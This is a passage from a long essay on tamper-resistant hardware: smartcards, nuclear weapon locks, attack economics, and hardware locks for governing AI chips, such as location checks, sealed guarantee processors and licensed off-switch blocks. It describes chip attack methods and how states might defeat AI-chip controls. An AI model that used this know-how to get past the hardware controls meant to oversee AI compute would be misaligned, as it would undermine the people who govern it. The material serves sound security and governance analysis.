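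Few products reach this level. IBM's engineers proposed six levels of physical protection. The US government adopted the first three as Levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as Level 4, which left a wide gap between Levels 3 and 4. Anderson writes that someone can sometimes defeat a Level 3 device with a Swiss army knife, and that a banker buying one probably won't know how far it falls short of Level 4. IBM also sold a Level 3 version of the 4758 with weaker tamper detection.

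A certificate also covers only what the laboratory tested. The 4758's certificate didn't cover the banking software that Anderson and Bond attacked. Anderson also mentions a smartcard whose operating system had a very high rating but ran on a chip with no real defence against someone probing its circuits. A robot manufacturer could make the same mistake by advertising a certified security chip while leaving its connection to the motors unprotected.

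### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a US nuclear weapon without the right code. It is probably the best counterexample to the claim that whoever holds a machine can make it do what they want.

Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, explains that the US ordered locks on its nuclear weapons because it worried about the countries that hosted them and about enemies overrunning its bases, not because it distrusted its own officers. Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, with a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry on the tarmac. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

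The earliest locks were three-digit combination locks. Early electrical versions were attached to the weapon's circuitry, and designers realised that a thief could wire around them. A design memo from 1961 proposed putting the part that checks the code deep inside the weapon, where it would interrupt the arming circuits. A thief would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together to get past it. In later designs, a protective skin surrounds the lock or the whole weapon, and breaking through it damages the weapon beyond use.

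In 1987, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver described the locks on nuclear weapons. In the most advanced versions, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. They reported the belief that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't detonate it without the code.

The limit on wrong guesses makes a short code safe. A six-digit code has a million possibilities. If the lock allowed ten guesses (the real number isn't public), a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. With no limit and one guess every ten seconds, the thief could try every code in about 116 days.

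The count of wrong guesses needs as much protection as the passcode. Apple's iPhone 5c locked after ten wrong guesses, but in 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov showed that this didn't stop someone who could open the phone. He copied the contents of its memory chip, made a few guesses and restored the copy, which also restored the old count.

### What is known about these locks and what is guesswork

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, describes the lock and two related features. A command disablement system lets a person make the warhead inoperable without violent destruction. An active protection system senses attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. According to the handbook, neither feature is on every weapon, so not every US warhead would wreck itself if a thief opened it.

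How the code works inside the weapon is still secret. One guess is that it turns a set of mechanical rotors until they complete a circuit. Another is that it decrypts information the weapon needs to detonate. The second design would be stronger because it would have no single switch to bypass, but no public evidence shows that any weapon uses it.

The popular story that the secret code for American missiles was 00000000 for years is poor evidence against the locks inside the weapons. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) says that the story confuses permissive action links with separate "use control" systems. If the missile code really was all zeros, the people who cared most about being ready to act had left the lock open, much as someone had left the key of the safety controllers in the "program" position.

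No public record exists of a thief trying to defeat one of these locks, so confidence in them comes from design reviews and tests that outsiders can't check. Officials have made more modest claims than Stein and Feaver, describing the locks as a way to delay unauthorised use. But unlike an Xbox owner, an attacker can't buy spare nuclear weapons to practise on.

The lock doesn't have to hold forever, either, because it is one part of a larger system. A lock that delays a thief for several days may be enough if soldiers arrive within hours. According to the Department of Defense, at least two screened and knowledgeable people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other. Armed forces guard the weapons and practise against mock attackers. If they lose control of a weapon, their orders are to take "any and all actions necessary"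 to regain it immediately. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency also helps prepare for the recovery of stolen weapons.

The US also cares far more about preventing a detonation than about getting a stolen weapon back intact, so it can accept a lock that destroys the weapon, although the thief would still have the nuclear material.

### Smartcards and pay television

Permissive action links protect a small number of guarded objects, whereas companies give smartcards to millions of strangers. Each card has a chip with its own processor and memory, which is meant to keep its keys secret from the person carrying the card.

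When Anderson was a banker in 1986, a salesman assured him that smartcards were secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that no customer would pay for serious security until about 1995.

In 1993, broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been picking up free from British satellites. In Germany and some other countries nobody could buy it legally, so many young engineers and computer scientists began looking for flaws in the smartcards that decrypted the broadcasts. The cards often shared one secret key, so a person who broke one could sell any number of copies. Selling forged cards was also legal in some countries, including Canada until 2002.

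Some early attacks did not tamper with the chip. Broadcasters gave new customers a card that unlocked every channel, then sent messages over the air to cancel the channels the customer hadn't paid for. Pirates sold a device that sat between the card and the decoder and discarded those messages. The DDRop attack on servers similarly drops chosen writes to memory.

After broadcasters stopped this, pirates began to read signals from the wires inside the chip. The broadcasters responded by hiding spare keys and algorithms in each genuine card. When forged cards appeared, the broadcasters switched the genuine ones to a spare, and the pirates' customers lost service until somebody repeated the attack. Then Oliver Kömmerling, a specialist in analysing chips, found a way to damage a chip so that it stepped through its whole memory and revealed the spares as well.

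Another generation of cards had a second chip for decryption. It always worked out the key for the current programme and passed it to the main chip, which checked whether the customer had paid. Pirates got the key by tapping the wire between the two chips.

Encrypting the wires didn't always help. Anderson and his colleague Markus Kuhn began publishing attacks on protected chips in the 1990s. One of Kuhn's targets was the DS5002, a processor that encrypted everything it stored in its external memory. Without breaking the encryption, he fed the processor each of the 256 possible values of one encrypted byte until he saw it carry out an instruction with a visible effect, which told him how that byte was encrypted. After repeating this for a few more bytes, he could write a short encrypted program that made the processor output all of its memory. The attacks on Intel's and AMD's servers that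 match encrypted values to known data use a similar idea.

In 1995 the chipmaker STM added a sensing mesh to the surface of its chips. It resembled the 4758's mesh, but a smartcard has no battery, so the chip could check the mesh only when a card reader supplied power. An attacker could defeat this protection by keeping the card switched off while using a focused ion beam to cut a path through the mesh and repair the damage.

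In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that could protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 he thought that an attacker might have to spend a year and more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. But by 2019 attackers were catching up. Chinese laboratories charged about 30 cents per logic gate to work out a chip's design, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. Researchers had also learned to read a chip's entire stored memory with an electron microscope, with only about half a dozen errors in 256K.

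Smartcards still work well enough for banks, because someone who breaks a bank card can steal only from that customer's account. The television companies also reduced their losses, partly with better chips, but much of the improvement came from suing pirates. The companies could also replace a type of card fairly cheaply once pirates had broken it, which is much harder when the lock is part of a robot's main processor.

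### The costs of self-destruction

The more sensitive a tamper sensor is, the more often it destroys secrets that nobody was trying to steal. The hold of a cargo plane can reach −40°C, which is cold enough to make some security modules erase themselves on the way to the customer. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived. Each 4758 generated its own secret keys before it left the factory, so everyone who afterwards stored or transported it had to keep it within a safe temperature range.

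Suppose a company has 100,000 robots, and each has one false alarm every 1,000 years on average. About 100 robots a year will erase their keys even though no one has tampered with them. If five people a year really try to open one, and the sensors detect all five, fewer than 5% of the alarms are genuine. The company will be under pressure to treat every alarm as a fault and reactivate the robot.

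But reactivation gives attackers another way in. A robot that has erased its secrets has nothing left to authenticate it as the original, so an attacker could modify one and send it in for reactivation as a false alarm. Smith and Weingart call the problem of telling a modified device from a real false alarm "basically unsolvable". IBM designed a way to revive a 4758 that would have marked the card as revived, but its support team decided not to offer it.

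The owner also needs a way to restore the lost keys, and the backup may be easier to steal than the original. Banks were supposed to have two or three managers enter separate parts of a key after each repair. Anderson found that managers often gave all the parts to the engineer to save themselves the trouble. He also found paper copies of cash machine keys in a bank branch's correspondence file, where any employee could read them.

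Sealing a computer also makes it harder to cool. Dyer and colleagues write that this limited how fast the 4758's components could run, and its processor ran at only 99 MHz. An AI server produces far more heat and has to shed it without openings that an attacker could use.

A few companies are trying to solve this. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forward-looking survey of the field from early 2026, mentions Tamper Sec, a start-up developing physical protection that owners could add to existing servers. Other proposals would enclose individual AI chips. An enclosure around the whole server could detect someone installing an interposer on the memory, but technicians would have to open it whenever they replaced a memory module. IBM could put the 4758's batteries outside the sealed core, but memory has to be inside the enclosure to be protected from interposers. The survey concludes that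 progress seems to have stalled because the work is expensive and may not bring in much revenue.

Another proposal is to destroy the processor. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the description of a conference talk, reports eight tests with small explosive charges on a GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker considers the method ready for immediate use, but these results don't support that. A data centre would also need permits, trained staff, approval to ship the equipment and a safe way to dispose of it. Still, destruction may be the only response that works for a chip like Taalas's, because its weights are part of the circuit and cutting the power can't erase them.

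An attacker may also want the device to destroy itself. Someone who can't steal a bank's keys from a 4758 could still deprive the bank of them by chilling the card. A saboteur with a few minutes at a nuclear weapon might enter wrong codes until it stopped working, which is another reason to guard the weapons. A burglar could disable a security robot the same way, and a care robot might disable itself while lifting a patient. Some attacks could work from a distance. Anderson warns manufacturers that someone might send out a corrupt update to destroy every unit of a product. Designers can make such sabotage harder by requiring stronger signs of tampering before the device responds, but that also makes it easier for a careful thief to avoid triggering the response.

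## The argument that physical access always wins

The best tamper-resistant devices have held out for years against skilled attackers with physical access, but many security engineers believe that physical access always defeats a device's protections. The classic statement of this view is in Scott Culp's 2000 essay for Microsoft, *10 Immutable Laws of Security*. His third law is that a computer stops being yours once a "bad guy" has unrestricted physical access to it.

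Culp's examples include smashing the computer with a sledgehammer, holding it for ransom, moving its hard drive to another machine and replacing the chip that enforces the start-up password. Not all of these are relevant to a safety lock. Smashing a robot deprives its owner of it but doesn't make it do anything the lock forbids. Replacing the password chip is much closer to what the Connors do in the garage.

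Microsoft published the laws to explain why it couldn't fix some of the problems people reported to it. Johansson (2008), in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, recalls that Microsoft used the third law to dismiss several such reports. One concerned a start-up disk that let anyone at the keyboard set a new administrator password within a minute or two. Microsoft later cited the law on its developer blog to dismiss a report of an attack from a USB drive, because Windows can't protect a computer while another operating system is running on it. Intel and AMD responded to the attacks on their servers' memory in much the same way. Used like this, the law is mostly about who has to fix a problem and gives little idea of how hard a particular lock is to break.

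### Possible, affordable or repeatable

The claim that physical access always wins can mean three things. One is that someone with enough time, money and spare copies of the hardware could remove the lock. Another is that removing the lock costs the attacker less than the result is worth to them. The strongest is that the attacker could remove the locks from thousands of machines before anyone noticed and reacted.

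A hardware lock that can be broken is useless only if the break is also affordable. People who defend the law tend to show only that a break is possible, and then conclude that the locks are useless. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley criticises the assumption behind this step, that a computer is secure only if it blocks every possible attack. On that assumption, blocking nearly all attacks is worth no more than blocking none. Yet most internet users ignore most security advice and escape regular harm. Herley's explanation is that attackers are scarce and have costs. Even if there were two million attackers, the two billion users he considers would outnumber them a thousand to one. He accepts the all-or-nothing standard for systems that need very high assurance, which may well include a robot that can injure someone.

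Microsoft has since moved partway towards Herley's position. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* keeps the third law, changing "bad guy" to "bad actor", but adds ten laws about risk. The first defines success as ruining the attacker's return on investment.

### The five premises

Applied to a safety lock, the full argument has five premises:

1. The lock is a physical object in the attacker's hands.
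2. An attacker can read, alter or replace anything physical.
3. The attacker can try again, or practise on copies.
4. Nobody outside notices in time.
5. The capability the attacker wants survives the removal of the lock.

Detection matters a great deal to the claim that someone could repeat a break on thousands of machines, though it hardly matters to the claim that a break is possible.

### Does the attacker hold the whole lock?

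A designer can keep part of the lock outside the machine. In explaining Microsoft's seventh law, Culp advises keeping encryption keys offline where possible. However well a computer hides a key, its software has to be able to find it, so a determined attacker can find it too.

A thief who moves an encrypted drive to another computer gets only scrambled data, so Johansson considers the third law "on the shakiest ground" of the first three. But Microsoft's BitLocker normally keeps the key in a security chip inside the computer so that the computer can start without anyone present. A well-funded thief can let it start and then attack it while it runs. If the key is on a separate device, the thief also has to get that device, perhaps by threatening the person who carries it. Johansson concludes that the law still applies but fewer attackers can now take advantage of it.

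A robot could similarly request permission from its manufacturer's server before turning on a dangerous function. But something in the robot has to act on the server's answer, and the attacker has the robot. If the answer is just a yes or a no, the attacker can try to make the robot behave as though it had received a yes. The server provides much more protection when it supplies something the robot can't work without.

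The word "unrestricted" also limits when the law applies. Microsoft recommends protecting each computer in line with its value and keeping important servers in a locked room. This advice is consistent with the law because a locked room keeps an attacker from getting unrestricted access.

### Is anything physical out of reach?

The obvious objection to the second premise is that Anderson's group spent five years trying to break the IBM 4758's hardware and failed. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that the best modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack.

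A defender of the premise can reply that somebody will eventually find a new type of attack, as has happened several times with smartcards. But this reply applies to any unbroken lock, however good, so it gives no reason to expect a break this year rather than in fifty years.

Some designers have tried to avoid storing a key at all by using a physical unclonable function, which derives the key from tiny irregularities that nobody can reproduce in an object. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when Sandia National Laboratories suggested mixing chopped optical fibre into banknote paper to give each note its own pattern. In 2000 Oliver Kömmerling, the chip analyst who had defeated the spare keys in pay-TV cards, and Fritz Kömmerling proposed putting metal fibres in a chip's packaging and deriving the key from their arrangement, so that drilling through the packaging would destroy the key. Many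 chips now use a simpler version based on the values that some memory cells happen to take when the power comes on.

This leaves less for an attacker to read while the chip is off. However, a program on the chip has to read the key to use it, and an attacker can try to intercept the key then. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to predict the outputs of more ambitious designs, which were supposed to produce a different output for every input.

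### What the tampering theorems prove

In *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security* (2004), Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues modeled an attacker who can't read a device's secret memory but can change it in any way that a computer could feasibly calculate, then use the device and watch what happens. They proved that security against this attacker is impossible in general unless the device can destroy itself and contains some data that the attacker can't alter.

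Suppose a device signs messages with the secret key 1011. An attacker can learn the key without reading the memory. The attacker forces the first digit to 0 and asks for a signature. A valid signature would mean the digit was already 0. This signature is invalid, so the digit was 1, and the attacker changes it back and moves on to the next. Four tests reveal the whole key, and 128 tests would reveal a 128-digit key.

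The manufacturer could sign the contents of the memory and have the device check that signature before each use. If the device only refuses to work after a failed check, the refusal reveals the digit just as clearly as a bad signature does, so the device has to destroy its secrets instead. With a random key, each test then has a one in two chance of ending the attack, and the chance of getting through all 128 tests is 1 in 2^128, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

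The unalterable data is the manufacturer's public key. If it were in the changeable memory, the attacker could replace it with their own public key and sign every altered version. The check would then always succeed, so the device would never destroy itself and the digit-by-digit attack would work again. The attacker must also be unable to change the circuits that perform the check and the destruction, though they may know exactly how those circuits work. Gennaro and colleagues proved that, with these protections, a device can encrypt and sign securely no matter how the attacker alters its secret memory.

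The proof therefore needs one part of the device that the attacker can alter but not read, and another that they can read but not alter. If the second premise were literally true, neither part could exist. The theorem assumes that both exist, so it can't show whether they do. Several of the real attacks in earlier sections targeted exactly what the theorem assumes. For example, the induced errors in the Xbox One and Tesla's computer disrupted the processor as it ran and didn't affect the stored keys.

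A designer can still use the theorem to identify the few things that need the strongest physical protection: a public key, a check and a reliable way to erase the secrets. The theorem is less useful for a rule that doesn't depend on a secret. For example, someone who wants a robot's arm to move faster may be able to replace the motor controller without learning any key.

Other results depend on what the attacker can change. Gennaro and colleagues found that a device does not need the two extra protections if the attacker can cause only certain limited kinds of error. In *BiTR*, Choi, Kiayias and Malkin look for cryptographic schemes whose own structure gives them some resistance to tampering.

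*On the (Im)Possibility of Tamper-Resilient Cryptography* shows that an attacker can break encryption without touching the key. Encryption uses random bits so that the same message doesn't always produce the same result. An attacker who can tamper with each of those bits with probability p can break any otherwise secure encryption scheme with probability p. A device's source of random numbers therefore needs physical protection too.

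### Practising on copies

A device that destroys its secrets after one mistake leaves an attacker little room for trial and error if there are no spare units to practise on, as with a stolen nuclear weapon. But anyone can buy spare units of a consumer product. Even if each unit has its own key, what the attacker learns from one about the position of the sensors or the timing of a check applies to all the others.

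Sometimes the attacker doesn't need more units. Anderson explains that once a laboratory has worked out a smartcard's circuits, the customer can simulate the chip to look for software flaws and plan physical changes as often as they like, without setting off a real sensor. Copying another card of the same type then costs only as much as extracting its memory.

Smartcard makers had trouble protecting their limits on PIN attempts, as Apple did with the iPhone 5c. Early smartcards drew the voltage for writing to memory from the card reader, and cardholders could block it to stop some payphone cards from recording used units. Later cards generated the voltage themselves, but an attacker could destroy that circuit and then guess PINs without using up the permitted attempts. Anderson advises programmers to deduct an attempt and confirm the deduction before checking the PIN, and to give the attempt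 back only if the PIN is right.

### When an attack pays

Most attackers pay a large cost once, to work out the method, and a smaller one for every machine they open. Let F be the fixed cost, v the value of an unlocked machine to the attacker, and m the labour needed to unlock it. After n machines the attacker has gained n(v − m), so the attack pays when

n(v − m) > F.

The figures that follow are illustrative and don't describe a real robot. If F is $5 million, v is $20,000 and m is $2,000, each machine contributes $18,000. The attacker needs

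$5,000,000 ÷ $18,000 ≈ 277.8,

so the attack starts to pay at the 278th machine.

Now suppose half the machines destroy themselves during the attack, and each one destroyed costs the attacker $30,000. The attacker still pays for labour on every machine, so the expected gain per machine is

½ × $20,000 − ½ × $30,000 − $2,000 = −$7,000.

The attack never pays, because each additional machine adds to the expected loss. Smaller rates of destruction also make a large difference:

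| Machines destroyed | Expected gain per machine | Machines needed to recover $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18,000 | 278 |
| 10% | $13,000 | 385 |
| 20% | $8,000 | 625 |
| 30% | $3,000 | 1,667 |
| 36% | $0 | Never |
| 50% | −$7,000 | Never |

Self-destruction would also deter attackers who copy a published method, unless that method includes a way to prevent the destruction. Publication cuts F almost to zero for them, so without self-destruction their first machine already brings in $18,000. With self-destruction, they would lose $7,000 on each machine, whatever the value of F.

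The result depends on who bears the loss. A thief who stole the robots loses only the resale price of each one destroyed. At a resale price of $10,000, the thief would gain an average of $3,000 per machine even if half were destroyed, and would break even at 1,667 machines.

Labour may also get cheaper with practice. In *The Cost of Repetition*, Fruböse and Hetzel (2026) argue that risk analysts should account for how the cost of an attack changes as the attacker repeats it. Lock picking, for example, gets cheaper with experience, whereas breaking into cars costs about the same each time. For attacks that do get cheaper, they suggest that each doubling of the total number of attacks cuts the cost of the next one by 10% to 25%. With a 20% cut and no machines destroyed, the labour in the example falls from $2,000 on the first machine to about $336 on the 256th. This only lowers the break-even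 point from 278 machines to 257, because labour was already a small part of the total cost. A manufacturer would gain more from making machines destroy themselves reliably than from making each one slower to open.

Software can change the sum more drastically. If an attacker can use their work on one machine to write a program that unlocks all the others over the internet, m is almost zero and they don't have to open any more cases. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Attacks that require getting close to each target aren't scalable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Knowing the name might open an occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

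A state may ignore the break-even point. It might be willing to pay more than $5 million to get the AI model inside a single machine or to learn how an enemy's robots work. Herley notes that cost no longer limits an attacker if the prize is infinitely valuable. No prize is, but a government at war may act as though one were. The calculation also doesn't apply to someone who wants to use a robot to hurt a particular person, since they aren't trying to make a profit. They probably couldn't afford to develop the method, but they might be able to follow a published one.

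### Does anyone notice?

Detection can make an attack unprofitable even if every attempt succeeds. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), consider a thief who uses one secret flaw against a series of victims. Each use carries some chance of exposing the flaw, after which the manufacturer repairs it and the thefts stop. They show that the flaw is worth

expected profit per use ÷ chance of exposure per use.

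If each machine is worth $18,000 to the thief and carries a 1% chance of exposing the method, the flaw is worth $1.8 million, so nobody out for profit would spend $5 million to find it. The attack is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 0.36% per machine. At that rate, the thief can use the flaw on an average of about 278 machines before someone discovers the method, which is enough to recover the $5 million. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the value of the flaw.

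This model is too optimistic about hardware locks in two ways. First, it assumes that the manufacturer can repair a flaw once it is known, but no update can repair the boot code in an iPhone or Nintendo Switch that someone has already bought. Second, unlike a robbery victim, an owner who unlocks their own robot has no reason to report it. If that robot never connects to the manufacturer again, the chance of exposure per use may be close to zero.

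The model fits better if the attacker wants customers. Someone who sells thousands of unlocked robots has to advertise, and the manufacturer can read the advertisements. An agreement between states could rely on inspectors instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that locks on AI chips don't have to be unbreakable. They need to make breaking the rules more expensive than following them for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence that inspectors can find later when the attacker is a state.

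### Does the capability survive?

A safety lock typically blocks something the machine can already do. If a program limits a robot arm to a slow speed but the motor can go faster, anyone who removes the limit can make the arm move faster. Tesla's requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel was a removable check of this kind, since the car could drive without the check.

The argument is much weaker if the function needs a secret that the attacker doesn't have. Pay-TV pirates could ignore the payment check on some cards because those cards worked out the key for every programme, whether or not the customer had paid. If a card lacks the secret needed to work out a channel's key, removing its checks won't produce a picture.

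A manufacturer could apply this to a robot by encrypting the AI model and sending the key from a server each time the robot starts. But the robot then holds the key while it runs, and an attacker who captures the key once can keep using it until the manufacturer changes both the key and the encrypted model. Even that wouldn't help if the attacker had already copied the decrypted weights. Keeping the model on the server is safer because the robot receives only instructions for its next few movements. If its owner cut it off from the server, the robot might still be able to balance and grip but not plan a task. It would also stop being useful whenever the network failed.

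The attacker could respond by connecting a different model. The manufacturer's secret therefore offers less protection as the models that anyone can download get better at controlling robots.

Another approach is to make the lock hard to separate from the function it restricts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through an AI chip, so that there is no single part to remove. The simplest approach is to leave the capability out. If a robot has a weak motor, an attacker would have to fit a stronger one to make the robot stronger, but the robot also couldn't lift anything heavy for its owner.

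### Which claims survive

The claim that a break is possible holds for removable checks on machines that the attacker can keep indefinitely, and evidence from consoles, phones and cars supports it. For the best sealed modules, the claim is a reasonable guess, but no public attack on the IBM 4758's hardware confirms it. The claim fails for a function that depends on a secret or computation kept elsewhere, because having the machine doesn't give the attacker access to either.

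"Always" is too strong, because attackers can't always afford to break a lock. The equipment for the attacks on server memory and Tesla's computer was cheap, but nobody broke the Xbox One until there was little left to gain from doing so. A government can also afford to break some locks that a thief can't.

The claim that someone can repeat a break on thousands of machines without detection is the weakest, because it needs all five premises. It is most plausible when the machines share a secret or a software flaw and rarely connect to anything. If someone has to open each machine by hand, Ansari considers attacks on thousands of chips economically implausible even for a state. He is more worried that a state could add a hidden weakness during design or manufacturing, which would then be in every chip of a production run.

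A break that can't be repeated can still be dangerous on a household robot, though, because one owner following a published method could injure someone with a single robot.

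## Locks on AI chips held by a rival

A single unlocked AI chip is of little use for training a leading AI model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek ran 2,048 chips for 56 days to train its V3 model. An attacker would have to defeat the lock on each of thousands of chips, so a chip lock has a better chance of working than a lock on a household robot. But the attacker may be a government, which has better laboratories than any console owner.

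Researchers have proposed these locks for two main purposes. One is to enforce export controls. American rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Ansari points out that the rules themselves give officials no way to check who has a chip after it is sold or whether it has moved to another country.

The other purpose is to make a treaty possible. Two rival governments might both want to limit dangerous AI training, but neither wants to hold back unless it knows that the other is doing the same, and neither wants to show the other how its models work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips themselves to check compliance, so that neither government has to trust the other's inspectors with its secrets. In both cases, the lock restrains the chip's owner, who can keep the chip for years.

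### Finding a chip without controlling it

Some proposals would only check where a chip is. A server with a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 150t kilometres away.

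For example, Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and therefore isn't in Beijing. A slow answer proves much less, because the network might have been busy. The method therefore needs servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

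A location check is reliable only if the signing key stays secret. TEE.fail extracted such keys from server processors, though not from Nvidia's AI chips. The check also can't show who is using a chip over the internet.

A chip that stops responding to location checks may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or disconnected. Officials then have to investigate, and a smuggled chip keeps working in the meantime. A stricter proposal, region locking, would disable any chip that couldn't prove its location. This would make smuggled chips less useful, but a network failure could shut down a law-abiding data centre. Region locking would also give a government power over another country's computers, beyond the information that location checks provide.

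Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. The ratings of some of them show how much harder it is to restrict a chip than to find it:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres | Deployable now |
| Software checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| A registry follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant hardware checks a chip's location | Needs research and development |
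| A chip counts its own calculations | Needs research and development |
| A chip stops working without a valid licence | Needs research and development |
| An authority disables a chip remotely | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| A training run starts only if several parties approve it with their keys | Speculative |

"Near-term" means engineers still have work to do but don't need fundamental research. Ansari's main finding is that a treaty would depend most on some of the least developed mechanisms.

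### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip pass through this processor, which can inspect them, sign statements about them and block them if its rules require it.

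Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model using more than a certain number of calculations. The guarantee processors in a data centre would count the calculations on their chips, combine the counts over encrypted connections and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. The other country could check the signature without learning the total or anything about the model. Under a stricter agreement, the processors would also stop the training at the limit.

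The rules could come from the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments that must all approve each change. The processor could also require an update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived. But the processor can only enforce rules about the computation itself. If someone uses a model to look for security flaws in a computer system, the processor can't detect whether they plan to repair the flaws or exploit them.

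The enclosure would detect tampering much as the IBM 4758 does, but erasing the keys wouldn't be enough. An AI chip without its keys can no longer sign statements, but it can still calculate, which is all that a country breaking a treaty needs. *Part II*, the technical volume of the proposal (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), therefore considers ways to destroy the chip. Charged capacitors could send a damaging surge through it, or many one-time switches inside it could change permanently. A more experimental option is a coating that burns when the sensors trigger it.

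Heat is a problem for this enclosure, as it was for the 4758. One Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure for an air-cooled chip would need openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting with metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to another loop outside.

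Repairs are also difficult. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians can't open an enclosure, one failed part could disable every chip inside. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but it would contain more parts that could fail, and an attacker who opened it would reach all the chips at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the rack can keep working after a few failures.

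Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states. They and Aarne describe threats such as an attacker who images the protected components and then physically alters them, for example to reset the count of calculations. Petrie and Aarne note that nobody has publicly broken the four products that then held the highest US certificate for tamper protection, but they think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. They don't know the cost per device, which matters a lot if a state has to open thousands.

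FlexHEG is still at an early stage. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, its projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the older, unlocked chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for leading AI development. Even if manufacturers had started work when the proposal came out in April 2025, the older chips would have remained useful for 3.7 to 7.9 years, until some time between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding the hardware to existing servers would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate from the chip.

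### Thousands of small licence checks

A single guarantee processor gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks through the AI chip. Each block performs a small task that the chip needs, such as directing data left or right, and stops when its licence runs out.

The licence works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero, so it does nothing.
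2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes this number to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and sends the signature back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

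The chip turns itself off unless it keeps receiving permission, so an owner couldn't keep it running by disconnecting it from the internet to avoid an "off" signal. The block also contains no secret key, so attackers couldn't extract one as they did from server processors.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and renewed every licence twice a day, the issuer would sign about 36 trillion numbers in five years. Each number has 128 bits, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

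Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. For 10,000 blocks, the total is at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the chip. This supports the paper's claim that the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, assuming that their transistors need about as much space as the others. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once the block also has to resist induced errors and side channels. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the transistors.

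The security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker in the threat model is a secret, non-governmental project with about a billion dollars. A state that openly tries to unlock its chips is a harder case, which the paper calls its "ambitious" threat model.

Two of the physical attacks the paper considers are inducing errors and editing the chip's circuits with a focused ion beam. To counter both, it proposes repeating the lock's circuit blocks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the useful circuits next to them. If disabling one block took an hour on a machine that rents for $100 an hour, disabling 5,000 blocks would take about seven months and cost $500,000 per chip. Doing this to 10,000 chips would cost $5 billion, five times the secret project's budget. The one-hour figure is only an assumption,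 and the paper notes that the parts of a modern AI chip are too small for most common ion beam tools to edit.

This calculation doesn't apply to a mistake in the design, which would be in every copy of the block. The paper therefore recommends putting several different kinds of block in each chip, some with different cryptography or none. To catch a hidden weakness added during manufacturing, it also suggests taking some finished chips apart and comparing them with the design.

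The issuer's key is another shared weakness. Anyone who stole it could license every chip, and if someone destroyed all copies, every chip would eventually stop working permanently. The paper recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

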